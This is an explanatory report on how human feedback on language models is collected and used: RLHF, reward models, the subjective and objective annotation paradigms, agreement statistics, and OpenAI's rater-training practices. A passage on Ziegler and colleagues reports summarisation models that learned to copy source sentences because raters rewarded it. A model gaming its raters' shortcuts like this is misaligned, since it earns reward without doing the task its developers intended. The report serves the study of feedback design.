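# Subjective and objective ways of collecting human feedback on language models, and what happens when annotation guidelines are left out

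## What is a rater asked to do, and what happens to the answer?

Human feedback on a language model means people's judgements of the text it produces. The model first learns from a very large body of text to predict which words are likely to follow a given passage. This makes it fluent, but it can still repeat the falsehoods and abuse in that text. Developers therefore show its answers to people, record which ones they judge better, and train the model further on those judgements. The literature calls these people annotators, labellers, crowdworkers or participants; this report calls them all raters. The best-known version of the method is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which *Three Models of RLHF Annotation* (Coyne, 2026) still describes as the dominant one.

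Ratings depend heavily on what raters think they are judging. Some researchers want each rater's own view, while others want every rater to apply one shared standard. Raters can only tell which is wanted from the task on the screen.

Suppose a man tells a chatbot that his sister stopped speaking to him after he refused to lend her money for her wedding. Their mother wants him to apologise, and he asks what he should do. The model produces two answers, one blunt and one warm. The blunt one says he owes nobody an apology for refusing a loan, and that he should tell his mother so, send his sister one short message offering to talk, and then leave it alone. The warm one acknowledges how painful the silence must be, describes what his sister may have felt, and then suggests he could apologise for the hurt without taking back the refusal. A rater reads the prompt and both answers, and clicks on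 one.

### From the click to the model

The click produces a preference pair, which consists of two responses to the same prompt and a record of which one the rater preferred. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes in unusual detail what happens next in InstructGPT, an early OpenAI system. The team hired about 40 contractors and, to collect comparisons faster, had them rank between four and nine responses at a time. A ranking of four responses contains six pairs, and a ranking of nine contains 36. The pairs in a ranking are far from independent, because they all come from one person's reading of one prompt. When the team shuffled them into the training data as if they were separate, the model overfitted in a single pass.

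The pairs are used to train a reward model, a language model modified to output a number instead of text. Training adjusts it so that the response the rater preferred tends to get the higher number. InstructGPT's reward model was trained on rankings of responses to about 33,000 prompts. A trained reward model can score responses that no person has read, and the last stage requires a great many of these scores. In that stage, the language model writes an answer, the reward model scores it, and a reinforcement-learning algorithm changes the language model so that high-scoring answers become more likely. A penalty for moving too far from the starting model limits how much training can change the language model to raise its scores.

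One click on the warm answer has almost no effect on the model, but a few thousand similar clicks, in conversations about quarrels with landlords or disappointing exam results, could train it to open with sympathy whenever anyone mentions a problem. If several raters judged the same pair, developers may first combine their choices, for instance by majority vote. A two-to-one split over the family dispute can then look the same in the data as a unanimous verdict.

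*Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) showed that developers can train on preferences without a separate reward model or reinforcement learning. The method trains the language model directly to raise the probability of the preferred response relative to the other one. It uses the same preference pairs, however, so any fault in the pairs still affects the model. Developers also increasingly use a second language model instead of people to choose between responses, but somebody still has to word the task.

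### What the rater has to go on

In the simplest setup, a rater is asked only which response they prefer. For the family dispute, a rater who hates being coddled picks the blunt answer, while one who has been through such a quarrel may pick the warm one, and both have done what was asked.

A researcher can instead name a quality. In *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Bai, Jones and colleagues (2022) asked Anthropic's crowdworkers to choose the "more helpful and honest" of two responses, and largely left them to decide what the words meant. Asking for the more helpful answer changes the task slightly, because the rater may now set aside which answer is nicer to read and think about which would get the brother out of his difficulty. The rater still has to decide whether that is the answer with the clear plan or the one he would act on.

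The definition of "helpful" that raters are given can decide which of the same two answers wins. If the screen defines a helpful response as one that solves the practical problem in as few words as possible, the blunt answer wins. If it defines a helpful response as one that leaves the user feeling understood and able to act, the warm answer probably wins. Both definitions, like the brother, are invented for this example.

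Some annotation guidelines run to pages, with criteria and examples. Ouyang and colleagues defined helpful, truthful and harmless output, listed behaviours under each heading, and added rules for cases where the three conflict. A rater could still use these guidelines to support either answer to the brother. Being overly long or rambling counts against a response, which favours the blunt answer, but kindness and consideration towards other people count in its favour, which suits the warm one. For borderline cases, raters had to consider which output they would rather receive from a customer assistant who was trying to help them, so the decision still depended on their own preference.

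The labels "with guidelines" and "without guidelines" can be uninformative, as in the study by Bai and colleagues. Their crowdworkers were mostly free to interpret "helpful", but the task also linked to a page of expanded instructions with worked examples. According to that page, helping someone with a difficult personal situation might involve empathy and understanding, while a practical request called for a concise reply. A rater who had read the page would probably class the dispute as personal and choose the warm answer, but one who had skipped it, or who noticed that the brother wanted to know what to do, might not.

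It also matters whether raters wrote the prompt themselves. Bai's crowdworkers wrote their own messages to the model and then chose between the replies, so they knew what they had wanted. The InstructGPT raters mostly read prompts other people had written and had to infer the intent, and Ouyang and colleagues concede that the inference could differ from what the user meant. In the family dispute, a rater in the brother's place knows whether he wanted comfort or a plan, while any other rater has to guess.

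Small changes in wording can also lead raters to report someone else's opinion instead of their own. Coyne contrasts questions such as "Which best fits company policy?", which direct raters to the designers' view, with questions about what most people would find offensive, which direct them to the public's. A rater who prefers the blunt answer could sincerely choose the warm one if asked which answer most people would find helpful.

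### Ratings and comparisons

Choosing between two answers is called a comparison. A researcher can also show the answers one at a time and collect a rating for each, often on a scale from 1 to 7. Ratings carry information that comparisons lose. If a rater gives the blunt answer a 2 and the warm answer a 3, the ratings show that the warm answer is better and that both are poor, whereas a comparison would record only that the warm one was better. Kirk, Bean and colleagues (2023), in *The Past, Present and Better Future of Feedback Learning*, reviewed 95 papers and found that most comparison tasks gave raters no way to reject both answers.

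However, ratings are harder to give. *Bridging the Gap* (2023), a survey of human feedback in text generation, notes that reducing a complex output to one score is often hard and ill-defined, and that a single score may not distinguish outputs of similar quality. Comparisons tend to be easier to collect, which may be why researchers favour them for training, where they need more data.

The two formats can lead to different preferences. In *Peering Through Preferences*, Bansal, Dang and Grover (2023) collected ratings of single responses, worked out which response in each pair was rated higher, and checked the result against direct comparisons of the same pairs. Both formats allowed ties. On 500 pairs judged by people, the two formats gave the same result only 40.6 per cent of the time.

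That figure combines two kinds of disagreement. In about 45 per cent of all pairs, one format produced a tie and the other a winner. Ratings produce ties easily, since two quite different answers can both earn a 6. In about 14 per cent of all pairs, the ratings favoured one response and the comparison favoured the other. In one such case, raters comparing the responses found one dull and preferred the denser one, while raters scoring them singly marked the denser one down for its density and for straying from the task.

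The feedback format also affected the resulting systems, but the size of the difference depended on how people judged their answers. Bansal and colleagues trained one reward model on ratings and another on comparisons, both produced by the language model GPT-3.5-Turbo, and used each to pick the best of 64 candidate answers. When people judged the results by comparison, the comparison-trained system improved on the base model by 11.2 percentage points and the ratings-trained system by 5.3. When people judged by ratings, the comparison-trained system improved by 4.3 points and the ratings-trained system by 5.

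### Agreement, and agreement beyond chance

Some of the mismatch between ratings and comparisons may be ordinary disagreement between people. Bansal and colleagues also checked how often one rater's comparison matched the majority of three others, giving half credit when only one side called a tie, and found 62.7 per cent agreement. Applying the same rule to their table of ratings against comparisons gives about 63 per cent. The labels behind the two figures are built slightly differently, but by this measure the two formats disagree about as much as people using the same format do.

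Inter-rater agreement is how often different raters give the same answer to the same item, and its simplest measure is a percentage. The InstructGPT raters agreed with one another 72.6 per cent of the time. A separate group, who had not taken the screening test, agreed slightly more often, at 77.3 per cent. Bai and colleagues found about 63 per cent agreement between Anthropic's researchers and the crowdworkers, and called it poor.

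A percentage flatters the raters, though. Two people who click at random between two answers will agree half the time. Fleiss' kappa, which the statistician Joseph Fleiss introduced in 1971, corrects for this:

$$\kappa = \frac{P_o - P_e}{1 - P_e}$$

$P_o$ is the observed agreement and $P_e$ is the agreement expected by chance. The denominator is the most agreement beyond chance that raters could achieve, and the numerator is how much they did achieve. The value is 1 for perfect agreement, 0 for agreement at chance level, and negative when raters agree less than chance would predict. Each item needs the same number of raters, but they can be different people, which suits crowdwork.

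Suppose, in another invented case, that three raters each judge four prompts, with a blunt and a warm answer to each.

| Prompt | Chose blunt | Chose warm | Pairs of raters who agree |
|---|---|---|---|
| Family dispute | 2 | 1 | 1 of 3 |
| Unpaid deposit | 3 | 0 | 3 of 3 |
| Death of a friend | 0 | 3 | 3 of 3 |
| Failed exam | 1 | 2 | 1 of 3 |

The observed agreement is the average of the last column, (1/3 + 1 + 1 + 1/3) / 4, or 0.67. The expected agreement is the sum of the squares of each option's share of all the choices. Raters chose blunt six times out of twelve and warm the other six, so the expected agreement is 0.5² + 0.5² = 0.5. Kappa is then (0.67 − 0.5) / (1 − 0.5), or about 0.33.

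Now suppose the raters had leaned towards warmth, with two prompts going three to nil for the warm answer and two going two to one. The observed agreement is still 0.67. But the raters now chose the blunt answer only two times out of twelve, so the expected agreement rises to 0.72 and kappa falls to −0.2. The raters agree as often as before, but no more often than one would expect from people who nearly always choose the warm answer whatever the prompt.

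On a widely copied scale, a kappa between 0.21 and 0.40 counts as "fair", but the statisticians who proposed the scale in 1977 offered no evidence for its cut-offs. A low kappa also can't show whether raters were careless or were careful but wanted different things from an answer.

### What the file keeps

Rafailov and colleagues describe the dataset for preference training as a set of prompts, each paired with a preferred and a dispreferred response. Developers discard much of the raters' feedback when they convert it to this format. Bai and colleagues let raters mark how strong a preference was, but used the marks only to drop the weakest preferences and gave the remaining comparisons equal weight. Bansal and colleagues removed ties before training on comparisons, because ties provide no signal for that kind of training.

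The entry also doesn't record what question the rater was answering. Three raters might all choose the warm answer to the brother for different reasons. One liked it better, another thought most people would, and the third preferred the blunt answer but followed a line about empathy in the guidelines. Their entries would be identical. The same problem arises with InstructGPT. Ouyang and colleagues asked raters to put helpfulness first when judging training data, and truthfulness and harmlessness first in the final evaluations, but a bare preference pair looks the same under either rule. Developers can preserve the question as they wrote it by keeping their guidelines with the data, but the stored record usually shows only what each rater chose, not how the rater understood the question.

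## What is the difference between asking for a rater's own view and imposing a standard?

A stored preference doesn't show which question the rater was answering, so researchers have to choose the question before they collect any data. In *Two Contrasting Data Annotation Paradigms for Subjective NLP Tasks*, Röttger, Vidgen and colleagues (2021) named the two options, and several later papers use their names. The article, formally published in 2022, is about natural language processing (NLP) in general, but its main example is labelling social media posts as hateful or not. People hold different beliefs about what is hateful, and more than one is defensible. They argue that anyone building a dataset should decide whether to collect these different beliefs or encode one of them.

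In the subjective paradigm, originally called descriptive, designers invite raters to apply their own beliefs. In the objective paradigm, originally called prescriptive, designers ask every rater to apply one belief, which is written into the annotation guidelines. The original terms echo linguistics, where a descriptive grammar records how people speak and a prescriptive grammar sets rules for how they should. "Objective" here means that raters share a standard, not that the standard is correct. A rater who faithfully applies a company's rules on hate speech is working in the objective paradigm even if those rules are wrong.

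### What each paradigm is for

A researcher who wants to know how beliefs about hate speech differ needs the subjective paradigm, while an engineer who has to enforce a platform's content policy needs the objective one. Röttger and colleagues don't rank the two. In the family dispute from the previous section, subjective collection would show how many people prefer the warm answer, and perhaps which people. Objective collection would suit a company that has already decided its chatbot should be blunt.

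Subjective data works like a very detailed survey, showing where people's views differ and where they hardly do. In some studies, non-Black raters were more likely to label African American English as toxic, and young adults and people who identify as LGBTQ+ were more likely to find random social media comments toxic. In a study across eight countries, judgements of sexually explicit language varied a great deal, while raters everywhere considered support for mass murder very harmful. Developers can also train a model to predict each rater's answer separately, or the share of raters who would choose each label, and then estimate how acceptable a system's output would be to its users.

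Asking for raters' own views also has the difficulties of a survey. Researchers have to decide whose views the data should represent and then recruit enough of those people, which can mean dozens or hundreds of raters for every item. One toxicity study used 641 raters, but for only 15 texts. Most datasets have far fewer raters per item, too few to represent a population. Standard training methods are also designed for a single label per item. A majority vote supplies one but discards the minority views that the researchers set out to collect.

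The main benefit of the objective paradigm is control over what the model learns to do. The standard can be very detailed. For example, the guidelines for Facebook moderators that a whistleblower shared in 2021 ran to 300 pages. Written guidelines also let people see and challenge the chosen belief, but only if the designers publish them.

Good guidelines are hard to write. Their writers need to know both the subject and the data, and when they choose one belief for raters to apply, they may overlook people outside the majority. Raters then need training and enough time per item to look things up. Röttger and colleagues think these demands explain why the literature has shifted from untrained crowdworkers towards raters with relevant experience.

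### What disagreement means

Suppose twenty raters judge the family dispute, and eleven choose the warm answer and nine the blunt one. In the subjective paradigm, that split is a result, because it suggests that people disagree about how to answer the brother. A researcher who made the nine conform would lose that result.

In the objective paradigm, the same split means that some raters misapplied the guidelines or that the guidelines were unclear or incomplete for this case. Röttger and colleagues call such disagreement a "call to action". The designers can retrain the raters, have an expert correct the labels, or rewrite the guidelines and start another round. A low Fleiss' kappa is therefore a warning about quality when everyone is supposed to apply one standard, but when raters are supposed to give their own views, it can at best indicate how much the task divides them.

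A weakness of the subjective paradigm is that researchers can't easily tell a rater's sincere disagreement from a mistake without a correct label to compare against. They therefore can't assume that all disagreement reflects what raters believe.

Röttger and colleagues say that most NLP datasets were designed neither to collect raters' own views nor to apply a single standard. They call the result "an undesirable middle ground without a clear downstream use" because such data can't be used to survey raters' beliefs, which nobody asked for, or to train a model to follow one policy, which nobody gave the raters.

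The claim is probably too strong. In their own experiment, raters given only a short definition of hate speech disagreed about as much as raters asked for their personal feelings, which suggests that people fall back on their own views when instructions are brief. Data collected without an aim may then be poor subjective data, from raters whom nobody chose to represent anyone. Developers can still train on it, as Bai and colleagues did with crowdworkers who mostly interpreted "helpful" for themselves, but they won't have a clear account of whose judgement the model has learned.

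### Naming a quality is different from defining it

Röttger's framework leaves out an earlier choice, which is what raters should judge. Kirk, Vidgen and colleagues (2023) added this choice in *The Empty Signifier Problem*, which extends the framework to data for alignment, the usual word for steering a model towards human preferences or values. The political theorist Ernesto Laclau used "empty signifier" to mean a term with no fixed meaning that different groups fill for their own purposes. Kirk and colleagues think "alignment" is such a term, and that researchers should state what they mean by it in each dataset.

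The difference is who defines the words in the question. Researchers can set the definitions themselves, which makes them prescriptive, or leave them to the raters, which makes them descriptive. This choice is separate from how specific the question is. Researchers can ask broadly which output is better, or they can name a quality such as honesty or harmlessness. They can name a quality without defining it, or give raters pages of criteria for a question as vague as "which is best?"

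Four datasets from their survey cover the four combinations. OpenAI produced two of them, a set of comparisons between summaries and the feedback for WebGPT, a model that searched the web to answer questions. The LMSYS group published the third, which contains ratings from a public site that compares chatbots. The fourth is Anthropic's red-teaming data, for which people tried to provoke a model into harmful output.

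| | Broad dimensions | Specific dimensions |
|---|---|---|
| Prescriptive: designers define the terms | OpenAI summaries: raters say which summary is best, with a detailed description of what makes a summary good | WebGPT: raters judge helpfulness, with a video and detailed instructions meant to make comparisons unambiguous |
| Descriptive: raters interpret the terms | LMSYS: visitors say which answer is better, or that the two are tied or both bad | Anthropic red-teaming: raters choose between responses and decide for themselves what counts as harmful |

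Broad questions can bring out qualities the designers hadn't thought of. But the answers don't show why a rater preferred one output, and such questions may encourage shortcuts such as choosing the longer one. Definitions also matter more for some qualities than for others. Kirk and colleagues cite a Polish dictionary of 1745 that defined a horse by saying that everyone can see what a horse is. Raters likewise hardly need a definition of length, but they may have very different ideas of harmlessness.

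Real datasets don't always fit neatly into one cell of Kirk and colleagues' framework. Google gave raters of its LaMDA chatbot a detailed definition of safety but also told them to use their common sense. The red-teaming researchers deliberately left harm undefined, yet reported inter-rater agreement. Bai and colleagues' data are in the same cell as the red-teaming data, although their task linked to a page of worked examples. One OpenAI paper on summaries described evaluating them as subjective and, on the same page, treated differences between raters as noise. Kirk and colleagues acknowledge that a dataset's placement depends partly on who places it, and they intend the framework mainly for researchers to declare their aims in advance.

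### Why should a rater's answer count?

The two frameworks so far concern what researchers ask of raters. Coyne asks why developers should act on the answers, and distinguishes three roles that raters might have.

When raters act as an extension of the designers, they judge cases the designers don't have time to judge themselves. The designers therefore have no reason to defer to a rater they think is wrong. Ouyang and colleagues took this view with InstructGPT. They wrote that they were aligning the model to their own preferences as researchers, and they screened applicants partly on agreement with their own rankings.

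When raters serve as evidence, they supply information that the designers may lack. This can be a fact, such as whether a medication dose is correct, or a community's beliefs, such as whether people find an expression offensive. Designers who disagree with the raters therefore have a reason to change their minds. Coyne puts Bai and colleagues in this category because they chose crowdworkers mainly for the quality of their dialogues, didn't filter for agreement, and hoped for a "wisdom of the crowd".

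Raters in the role of authority have standing to decide what the system should do, whether or not their decision is correct. Coyne compares them to a small legislature. A lone crowdworker lacks this standing, but a random or representative group might have it if the developers agree to follow its decisions. Coyne's example is "jury learning", a 2022 method that lets a practitioner specify which groups should determine a classifier's output, and in what proportions. The example is imperfect because the practitioner still picks the jury.

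Each role affects how researchers should run a study. The table separates evidence about facts from evidence about community beliefs because the two call for different methods.

| Role | Whom to select | What to ask | How to validate | How to aggregate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Extension | People likely to judge as the designers would | Which answer fits the designers' policy | Compare with the designers' own answers; measure inter-rater agreement | Usually one verdict per item |
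| Evidence about facts | People with relevant knowledge | What the rater believes, given what they know | Measure inter-rater agreement | Usually one verdict per item |
| Evidence about a community's beliefs | A representative sample, or people who know the community well | What the community would think | Avoid both of those checks | Keep the share of raters on each side |
| Authority | A random, representative sample | What the system should be allowed to do | Avoid both of those checks | Depends on what is fair; majority rule is a starting point |

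Checking for agreement makes sense only when raters are supposed to converge. A representative sample of a divided public should disagree, so removing the dissenters makes the sample worse. For the same reason, Coyne rejects any mixture of extension and authority, because choosing raters who agree with the designers removes the independence their authority depends on. Evidence and authority combine more easily. For example, people accept a jury's verdict partly because juries tend to find the truth and partly because of how courts select them.

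The extension role belongs to the objective paradigm. The authority role mostly belongs to the subjective one, although a rater who votes as a representative may set aside a personal taste. The evidence role has features of both. Suppose a researcher asks several pharmacists which of two answers gives the right dose. Each gives their own professional opinion, and nobody has written a standard for them, which looks subjective. But if they disagree, at least one of them is wrong by a standard that exists even though the designers didn't set it, and the objective paradigm treats disagreement the same way.

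Questions about what most people find offensive are hard to classify, because the answer should depend on neither the rater's own feelings nor the designers' preferences.

The same data can also have different consequences depending on which role it plays. Imagine a representative sample in which 60 per cent of people want the warm answer to the family dispute. If the sample is evidence about public taste, the designers may still release a blunt chatbot. If it has authority, they have a reason to follow the majority even if they think it is wrong. Röttger's framework can't distinguish these cases, because the raters received the same instruction in both.

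Unclear instructions can mix the roles within one dataset, which Coyne calls fragmentation. For example, InstructGPT's raters could have judged whether outputs were helpful, truthful and harmless by company policy, community standards or their own views. Coyne suggests that this confusion partly explains why agreement is often low, but doesn't test the claim. He recommends splitting annotation into separate dimensions and giving each a suitable role. Fragmentation resembles Röttger's middle ground, but can arise in more ways.

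### Three meanings of "subjective"

The pharmacists show that asking people for their own view doesn't determine what kind of question it is. Researchers use "subjective" for at least three things: a question without a single right answer, an instruction to give one's own view, and a result that varies between people. These often occur together, but any of them can occur without the others.

*The PRISM Alignment Dataset* (Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues, 2024) contrasts "What is the capital of France?" with "Is abortion wrong?". Its raters judged chatbot responses without guidelines for what makes a response good. If a researcher asks, "In your own view, what is the capital of France?", the instruction is subjective but the question still has a correct answer, so a rater who sincerely answers Lyon is mistaken. Even if three raters in twenty answer Lyon, that variation doesn't make the answer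 a matter of opinion.

Rating an answer to the question is less straightforward. One chatbot response might be just "Paris", while another adds a paragraph about the city's history. Both are correct, and raters can reasonably differ over which they prefer. Raters who are asked to pick the better response are therefore judging both fact and taste, and they record both judgments with a single click.

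Agreement doesn't make a question objective. A company could tell its raters to reject any response that takes a side on abortion, and trained raters might apply the rule almost unanimously. Their agreement would show that the rule was clear, but it would be no evidence about whether abortion is wrong, or even whether a chatbot should stay neutral.

Variation in ratings doesn't show that raters hold different values, because people with the same values can disagree when the task is unclear or the data lacks context. *Beyond Consensus* (Xu and Jurgens, 2026), a survey of more than 110 works, traces disagreement to the data, the task and the raters, and separates systematic differences from random ones. *Not All Subjectivity Is the Same!* (2026) gives an example of an unclear task. If raters are asked to label "Berlin" in a sentence beginning "Berlin decided", some will mark it as a place and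 others as an organisation, unless the guidelines cover city names that stand for governments. The data can also cause disagreement, for example when a text contains a reclaimed slur and raters can't judge whether it is hateful without knowing who wrote it.

The right response to disagreement among raters depends on its cause. *Beyond Black-Box Labels* (2026) distinguishes labels that are unstable because the criteria are vague from items whose evidence supports several labels. Researchers can address vague criteria with tighter definitions and tie-breaking rules, and they can let raters record more than one label when the evidence supports several. *Maximizing Signal in Human-Model Preference Alignment* (2025) similarly arranges tasks on a scale from objective to subjective. Counting how often the name "Susan" occurs in a document is at the objective end, where an answer that differs from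 the rest is probably an error. Researchers should expect some valid disagreement on tasks towards the subjective end.

### Can guidelines remove the rater's judgement?

One objection to the dichotomy is that no guidelines cover every case. Röttger and colleagues accept this, noting that even long legal definitions of hate speech leave room for interpretation and that raters have to use personal judgement where the guidelines don't settle a case. Explicit guidance may also fail to remove a bias. In one study they cite, targeted prompts reduced racial bias in hate speech labels but did not definitively eliminate it.

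*Principles Do Not Apply Themselves* (Razeghi, 2026) makes a more general argument, drawing on hermeneutics, the theory of interpretation. A clearly stated principle can still leave open which features of a case matter, how broadly to read the principle, and how much weight it has against others. Something other than the principle must settle these points, so applying it always involves interpretation. In the case of the brother who refused the loan, a guideline that favours kindness doesn't settle whether kindness means sparing his feelings or considering his sister's. Another guideline could settle that, but somebody would have to interpret it too.

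Razeghi relies on measurements by Buyl, Khalaf and colleagues (2025), in *AI Alignment at Your Discretion*. They took two sets of human preferences about safety, the harmlessness data from Bai and colleagues and PKU-SafeRLHF, and had GPT-4o judge each pair of responses against 21 principles, one at a time. A pair counted as a consensus if GPT-4o favoured one response under at least one principle and never favoured the other, a conflict if it favoured different responses under different principles, and indifference if it never favoured either. Roughly 15 to 20 per cent of pairs were conflicts.

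Buyl and colleagues also counted how often human raters went against a consensus. Raters did so in 28.9 per cent of consensus pairs in Bai's data. In PKU-SafeRLHF the figure was 14.4 per cent for general preferences, 20 per cent for helpfulness and 14 per cent for safety. Buyl and colleagues call these choices arbitrary, which is unfair because the raters were never given the standard they were measured against. The 21 principles came from a separate project on public input into AI rules, and neither dataset had a complete list of the principles behind it.

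Buyl and colleagues acknowledge that GPT-4o's interpretations of the principles were also questionable. When they asked GPT-4o which response it preferred overall, its choice went against the consensus less than 1 per cent of the time, presumably because the consensus consisted of its own judgements. The percentages for human raters therefore measure how often they disagreed with GPT-4o's interpretation of a borrowed standard, not how often people depart from guidelines they have read.

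The finding about conflicts is more useful here because it concerns the principles themselves, though it too depends on GPT-4o's reading. Buyl and colleagues explain why better drafting may not solve the problem. Adding principles leaves fewer pairs undecided but creates more opportunities for conflict. Narrower principles conflict less often but may be irrelevant to more pairs. In either case, raters have to use their own judgment where the principles don't settle the choice.

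Guidelines can still be useful. He, Nadeem and colleagues (2025), in *Statutory Construction and Interpretation for Artificial Intelligence*, compare written rules for AI with statutes, which are also ambiguous in both wording and application. A rule to minimise harm, for instance, might cover only physical injury or also damage to someone's reputation. Legal systems manage such ambiguity with amendments, precedents and accepted methods of interpretation. He and colleagues tested two comparable measures, revising ambiguous rules and specifying how to interpret them, on 5,000 scenarios from WildChat, a collection of real chatbot conversations. Both made judgements significantly more consistent across a panel of interpreters. The study was about models that apply rules, so it is only indirect evidence about human raters, but it suggests that such measures can reduce variation in interpretation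 even if they never eliminate it.

The objection does weaken the idea that objective data contains only the designers' judgement. Where the guidelines are unclear, the data contains the raters' judgement instead, so Röttger and colleagues recommend recruiting raters with varied backgrounds and experiences even when the aim is to apply a single standard. The labels alone don't show whose judgement they reflect. *Let Guidelines Guide You* (2024) points out that raters working from guidelines don't usually record which guideline they relied on, and it found only one earlier method that required them to, for labelling antisemitic posts.

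## How do developers get many raters to apply one standard?

Guidelines never settle every case, so developers who want a single standard also hire people who already judge as the designers do, train them on worked examples, compare their answers with the designers' own, and rewrite the instructions when raters make mistakes. OpenAI's papers from 2019 to 2022 document this procedure in detail, including its failures.

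### A few lines of instructions

In *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (2019), Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues trained GPT-2, an early OpenAI model, to continue stories in a given style and to summarise news articles and Reddit posts. Raters from the company Scale AI saw four outputs at a time and picked the best. The instructions for Reddit posts were a few lines long. A good summary was useful, stated the important points accurately and made sense on its own, while a bad one included information that wasn't in the post. The researchers added about 100 comparisons they had labelled themselves.

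Scale used the researchers' description to teach the task to a few trusted raters, and collected items on which several of them agreed. It then hid these items in the freelancers' ordinary work as tests and removed freelancers who did badly, so freelancers had to agree with the trusted raters to keep the job.

The method worked for story styles, but the summarising models learned to copy whole sentences, doing so 71 per cent of the time for Reddit posts and 98 per cent for news articles. Raters nonetheless preferred their output to human-written summaries in 96 per cent of Reddit cases and 84 per cent of news cases. Ziegler and colleagues had told raters to penalise inaccuracy but had not mentioned copying, which is an easy way to be accurate. That can't be the whole explanation, because raters also preferred the first three sentences of the source to a human-written summary. The researchers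 suspect that some raters simply checked for copied text because it was quick.

An accident showed that the rules the team did write down affected the model. For the cheerful story-writing task, raters had to rate sexually explicit text very low. A programming error then reversed the reward while leaving the text fluent, and the model learned overnight to produce only sexually explicit text.

### Doing the task before writing the rules

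Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020), in *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, set out to fix the mismatch between what the researchers wanted and what raters rewarded. They defined the goal as summaries as good as possible "according to our judgments". Before writing instructions, they compared many summaries themselves, hired a few raters to do the same, and discussed the disagreements.

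The resulting guidelines listed six qualities in rough order of importance: capturing the essence of the post, clarity, accuracy, serving the same purpose as the post, brevity, and matching the post's style. When raters scored summaries instead of comparing them, they had a separate rubric for each quality. A summary with any statement that the post didn't support, however small, could score at most 5 out of 7 for accuracy. For news articles, where the human-written summaries had started out as bullet points, the team asked raters to care less about flowing sentences.

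The guidelines contained no firm rules for trading one quality against another, so raters had to learn that part of the standard through practice and feedback. New raters were paid to work through a shared set of comparisons. For some comparisons, they were told immediately which summary the researchers had chosen and why. The team kept raters who met a minimum for speed and for agreement with the researchers.

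The team checked raters' work throughout the project. Between 10 and 20 per cent of the questions each rater answered came from a shared pool, which let the team measure agreement and show raters where they had differed. Raters could ask for clarification in a chat room, at office hours or on video calls, and the team dismissed the weakest performers. It also watched for drift, a gradual change in the criteria raters use. Most batches included comparisons between an early model's summaries and human-written ones. A change in how often raters preferred the model's summaries would have suggested drift, but the rate stayed roughly constant.

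Someone who has read the original post may not notice that a summary is ambiguous, because they already know what it is supposed to mean. Guidelines can't easily fix this, so as part of the task, raters wrote down what each summary seemed to say before they saw the post.

### Putting the criteria in order

WebGPT quoted web sources in its answers, which made the answers slow to judge. In *WebGPT*, Nakano, Hilton and colleagues (2021) gave contractors a video and a detailed instruction document, put them through a paid trial of a few hours, and checked their work by hand. The researchers also completed about 100 comparisons themselves and had every rater do the same ones.

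A comparison took about ten minutes. The rater read the first answer, rated the trustworthiness of its sources, marked how well each claim was supported, and then repeated all this for the second answer. After comparing the two on several separate qualities, the rater gave an overall verdict, using these criteria in descending order of priority:

1. whether the answer contains unsupported information
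2. whether it answers the core question
3. whether it adds other helpful information
4. how coherent it is, and whether it has citation errors
5. how much irrelevant information it contains

An ordered list of criteria settles many of the conflicts that Stiennon and colleagues had left raters to work out through practice. If one answer covers the question more fully but makes an unsupported claim, the rater knows whether the claim outweighs the fuller coverage. But Nakano and colleagues treated the order as only a rough guide. They encouraged raters to use their best judgement, and irrelevant information could rank higher in extreme cases.

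The team also asked raters to judge whether a reliable source or common knowledge supported a claim, rather than whether the claim was true. Judging truth would have required independent research, which the team considered difficult and subjective. Raters can agree more easily on whether a claim is supported, although a well-supported claim may still be false.

For training, the team used only the overall verdict and merged "much better" with "better". When they tried to use some of the other annotations as well, they couldn't significantly improve the reward model's accuracy.

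### When the task can be anything

Summaries and sourced answers are narrow tasks, but InstructGPT had to respond to whatever OpenAI's customers typed, from story ideas to factual questions, so no list of criteria could anticipate every kind of prompt. Ouyang and colleagues wrote detailed instructions but also relied on choosing suitable raters, using a screening test to find applicants who were sensitive to the preferences of different demographic groups and good at spotting harmful output. According to Coyne, applicants flagged sensitive speech, ranked model outputs and wrote their own responses to sensitive prompts, which the researchers scored. Agreeing with the researchers less than 75 per cent of the time counted against an applicant but didn't automatically exclude them.

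The team first asked raters whether an output was "potentially harmful", but raters had to speculate too much about how somebody might use the text. It switched to narrower yes-or-no questions, such as whether the output denigrated a protected class, contained violent content or would be inappropriate from a customer assistant.

The team never fully settled what raters should do when a user asks for something harmful. Raters put helpfulness first when labeling training data, because any other rule would have required difficult design decisions that the team left for later. In the final evaluations, they put truthfulness and harmlessness first, which reflected what the team said it really cared about.

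### What the agreement figures show

Each team measured agreement differently, so the figures are easiest to compare within a row. Chance agreement is 25 per cent with four options and 50 per cent with two.

| Task | Raters with researchers | Raters with one another | Researchers with one another |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ziegler and colleagues: happiest of four story continuations | 44% | 38% | 62% |
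| Ziegler and colleagues: best of four Reddit summaries | 38% | 46% | 61% |
| Stiennon and colleagues: better of two Reddit summaries | 77% on a subset | 72% in the training data | 73% on the same subset |
| Nakano and colleagues: better of two answers, with half credit when only one side calls a tie | 74% | 73% | not reported |

(Ziegler and colleagues' main text gives 38 and 46 per cent as the agreement between researchers and raters, but their detailed results, which the table follows, assign those figures to pairs of raters.)

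In 2019, raters agreed with the researchers much less often than the researchers agreed with one another. A year later that gap had closed. Longer instructions may have helped, but the team had also begun training raters, keeping in close contact with them and retaining only those who agreed with the researchers often enough. That selection partly explains the high agreement. None of these projects had a comparison group working without guidelines, so their figures can't show how much the guidelines contributed.

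Screening isn't always necessary for high agreement. InstructGPT's unscreened raters agreed with one another slightly more often than its screened raters did. Stiennon and colleagues tried leaving out raters with poor agreement, but their reward model didn't improve.

Stiennon's researchers, who wrote the standard, also disagreed with one another. They agreed about 65 per cent of the time on the hardest comparisons and about 95 per cent of the time on comparisons they had discussed, so part of their standard was apparently set only in those discussions.

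Developers can also raise agreement by filtering the answers after raters have finished. In *HelpSteer2-Preference*, Wang, Bukharin and colleagues (2024) gave raters guidelines and examples, and had three to five of them judge each pair of responses. Raters had to choose a winner and say how much better it was, unless both responses were too bad to compare. Agreement on these raw answers was 0.489, measured by a weighted kappa that penalises large differences more than small ones. They then kept the three most similar answers for each pair and discarded pairs where even those were far apart, which raised kappa to 0.843. Removing pairs whose preference scores averaged zero raised it to 0.878. Keeping the three closest answers would make even careless raters look consistent, so 0.489 is a better measure of how well the raters shared a standard.

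### Asking about one rule at a time

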